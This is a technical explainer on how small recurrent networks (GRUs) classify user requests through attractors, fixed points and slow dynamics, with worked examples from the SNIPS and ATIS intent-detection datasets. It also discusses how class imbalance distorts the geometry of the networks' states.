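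### Steering without a running total

A single unit is enough to show how isolated attractors can classify a request. Let u be positive for music and negative for weather, with the update

new u = tanh(1.5u + v)

Here v is +0.5 for a music word, −0.5 for a weather word and 0 for any other word. The unit has stable points at about ±0.86 and an unstable point at 0, which is the boundary between the two answers. One music word, three neutral words and two weather words give the following:

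| Word | Running total | State u |
|---|---|---|
| music | 1 | 0.46 |
| neutral | 1 | 0.60 |
| neutral | 1 | 0.72 |
| neutral | 1 | 0.79 |
| weather | 0 | 0.60 |
| weather | −1 | 0.37 |

The first music word pushes the state off the boundary. The state keeps moving towards the stable point for music during the neutral words, although they contain no evidence. The two weather words then can't push it back across the boundary, so the answer remains music even though the running total favours weather. If the request continued with neutral words, the state would return to 0.86, the same value it would reach after two music words or ten, because the unit stores which side of the boundary the state is on but not how strongly the evidence favoured that side.

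Without the three neutral words, the state would end at −0.21, and the unit would agree with the running total. Early commitment therefore does less harm in short texts, where the state has little time to move on its own.

Early commitment also does less harm when the evidence rarely conflicts. A request usually has one purpose and often reveals it in the first word, such as "play" or "rate". Commitment can even help with a request like "Play Stormy Weather", where the last word points to the wrong intent but a state that has moved far enough towards music will stay there. A news article about a football club's finances contains evidence for two topics throughout, so a network that committed early would make more mistakes.

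This explanation is incomplete for the SNIPS networks, because they have more intents than stable points. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* suggests interpreting attractors as the centres of the regions for the intents, but in the GRU with 16 units at least four intents have no attractor of their own. Their final states still form separate clusters, probably because requests end before the state settles. The three requests that the paper traces word by word have only five to seven words. The readout needs the states to be in different places when the last word arrives, even if some of them would later move to the same stable point.

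Running the networks with zero input after each request would test this. If the GRU with 16 units has no attractors other than its three stable points, it would eventually give at most three different answers, so its accuracy on seven equally common intents could be no higher than about 43%. The limit would be 57% with four stable points and 71% with five. How quickly accuracy fell towards these limits would show how much the networks rely on requests being short.

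### How slow is slow enough?

The isolated points don't necessarily contradict the simplex account, because the two groups used different standards for a fixed point. Aitken and colleagues counted a state as fixed if it would hardly move during a text of average length. In a GRU trained on three AG News classes, they found that the state's speed across the triangle was below a tenth of the inverse text length, or about 0.003 per word, and even lower in a few areas near the corners.

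Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues kept only points where

½ ‖h − F(h, 0)‖² < 10⁻⁸

which means a speed below about 0.00014 per word, 20 times stricter. Applied to the AG News triangle, this threshold might leave only a few points near the corners. Conversely, the SNIPS networks could have a slow surface between their isolated points that the search discarded. A state moving at 0.003 per word would cover only 0.02 during a seven-word request, which is negligible next to clusters several units apart.

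A theorem in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* makes this similarity precise for continuous-time systems. If states return quickly to a bounded surface and then drift along it at a speed of at most η, a change of at most η to the dynamics is enough to turn the surface into an exact continuous attractor. A few stable points connected by very slow drift are therefore close to a continuum, even though the two look entirely different in a plot of fixed points. Their behavior differs noticeably only over long periods, as it did in the networks trained to track an angle.

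The eigenvalues at the saddles would help show which description fits the SNIPS networks. With an unstable eigenvalue of 1.01, a small lead for one intent would grow by 7% over seven words, and the network would behave almost like a counter. With 1.5, as in the single-unit example, the lead would grow 17-fold. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used the eigenvalues to classify the fixed points as stable points or saddles but did not publish time constants. The compact clusters and the lack of fixed points near the starting state suggest that the networks do more than count, but the number of fixed points alone is not enough to show this.

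Networks also need less precise integration to classify short texts. An eigenvalue of 1.05 would magnify the first word's effect about 1,000-fold over a 143-word Yelp review, ruining the prediction, but by only 41% over a seven-word request. Networks trained on requests can therefore keep saddles and stable points that training on reviews would have to eliminate.

Text length is probably not the only cause. GoEmotions comments average 16 words, and Aitken and colleagues still found a two-dimensional region of slow points in networks trained on them. Those networks were also much larger and were trained with a penalty on their weights. To separate the causes, one could train networks of both sizes on SNIPS and on AG News texts cut to seven words, and apply the same speed threshold to all.

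### When one intent dominates

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* repeats part of the analysis on ATIS, a set of 5,871 real requests for flight information. The set has 26 intents, but almost 74% of the requests have the intent "flight". The network is a GRU with 64 hidden units and 64-dimensional embeddings. It is trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at each training step. The analysis covers the 16 intents that occur in both the training and the test data.

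The GRU labels 93.7% of the test requests correctly. Always answering "flight" would be correct for 71% of them. Averaged over intents, with each intent counting equally, the GRU labels only 68% of requests correctly.

Nine principal components account for 95% of the variance, fewer than the 15 dimensions of a full simplex. However, this measure gives little weight to rare intents. Of the 888 test requests, 632 are about flights and 6 are about meals. If each of these intents moved the state equally far along its own direction, the flight direction would have about 30 times as much variance as the meal direction. The GRU could have a separate direction for meals that the nine components leave out, so their number is weak evidence of how many quantities the GRU stores.

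The paper also examines whether each intent's final states form a separate cluster and whether its readout vector points at their centre. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2025), in *Bias in Intent Detection*, had proposed both properties as ways to detect bias. The table shows six of the intents, with accuracy given as an F1 score, which combines missed requests and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier:

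| Intent | Training requests | F1 | Silhouette | Cosine with readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Airport | 20 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Distance | 20 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| Flight number | 12 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Meal | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

Common intents such as "flight" have separate clusters and well-aligned readout vectors. "Meal" and "distance" have neither, and their final states merge with those of other rare intents. "Flight number" forms a cluster, but its readout vector is poorly aligned with it. "Aircraft" overlaps with its neighbours, yet the GRU classifies it fairly well because its readout vector is aligned with its final states.

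The paper attributes the distorted geometry to class imbalance, as Aitken and colleagues did for the missing dimension in their emotion networks. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, since "airport" and "distance" have 20 training requests each but very different F1 scores. Requests for one intent may be worded more distinctively than requests for the other. Training the GRU on equal numbers of requests per intent would show how much of the distortion remains without the imbalance.

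Low separation does not always mean that the network has failed. The paper counts "flight+airfare", with a silhouette of 0.03, among the collapsed intents, but requests with this label ask for both a flight and its price. They contain evidence for both the "flight" and "airfare" intents, so their final states should lie between those two clusters.

A class's score also depends on two quantities that the cosine ignores, the length of the class's readout vector and its constant b. Training probably raises b for "flight" because that is usually the right answer, so some of the errors on flight numbers may come from this constant rather than from a misdirected readout vector.

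The paper gives fixed points only for SNIPS, so it is unknown whether the rare ATIS intents lack stable points of their own. Even if they do lack them, that would not by itself explain the errors, because the SNIPS networks also have fewer stable points than intents and still classify requests accurately.
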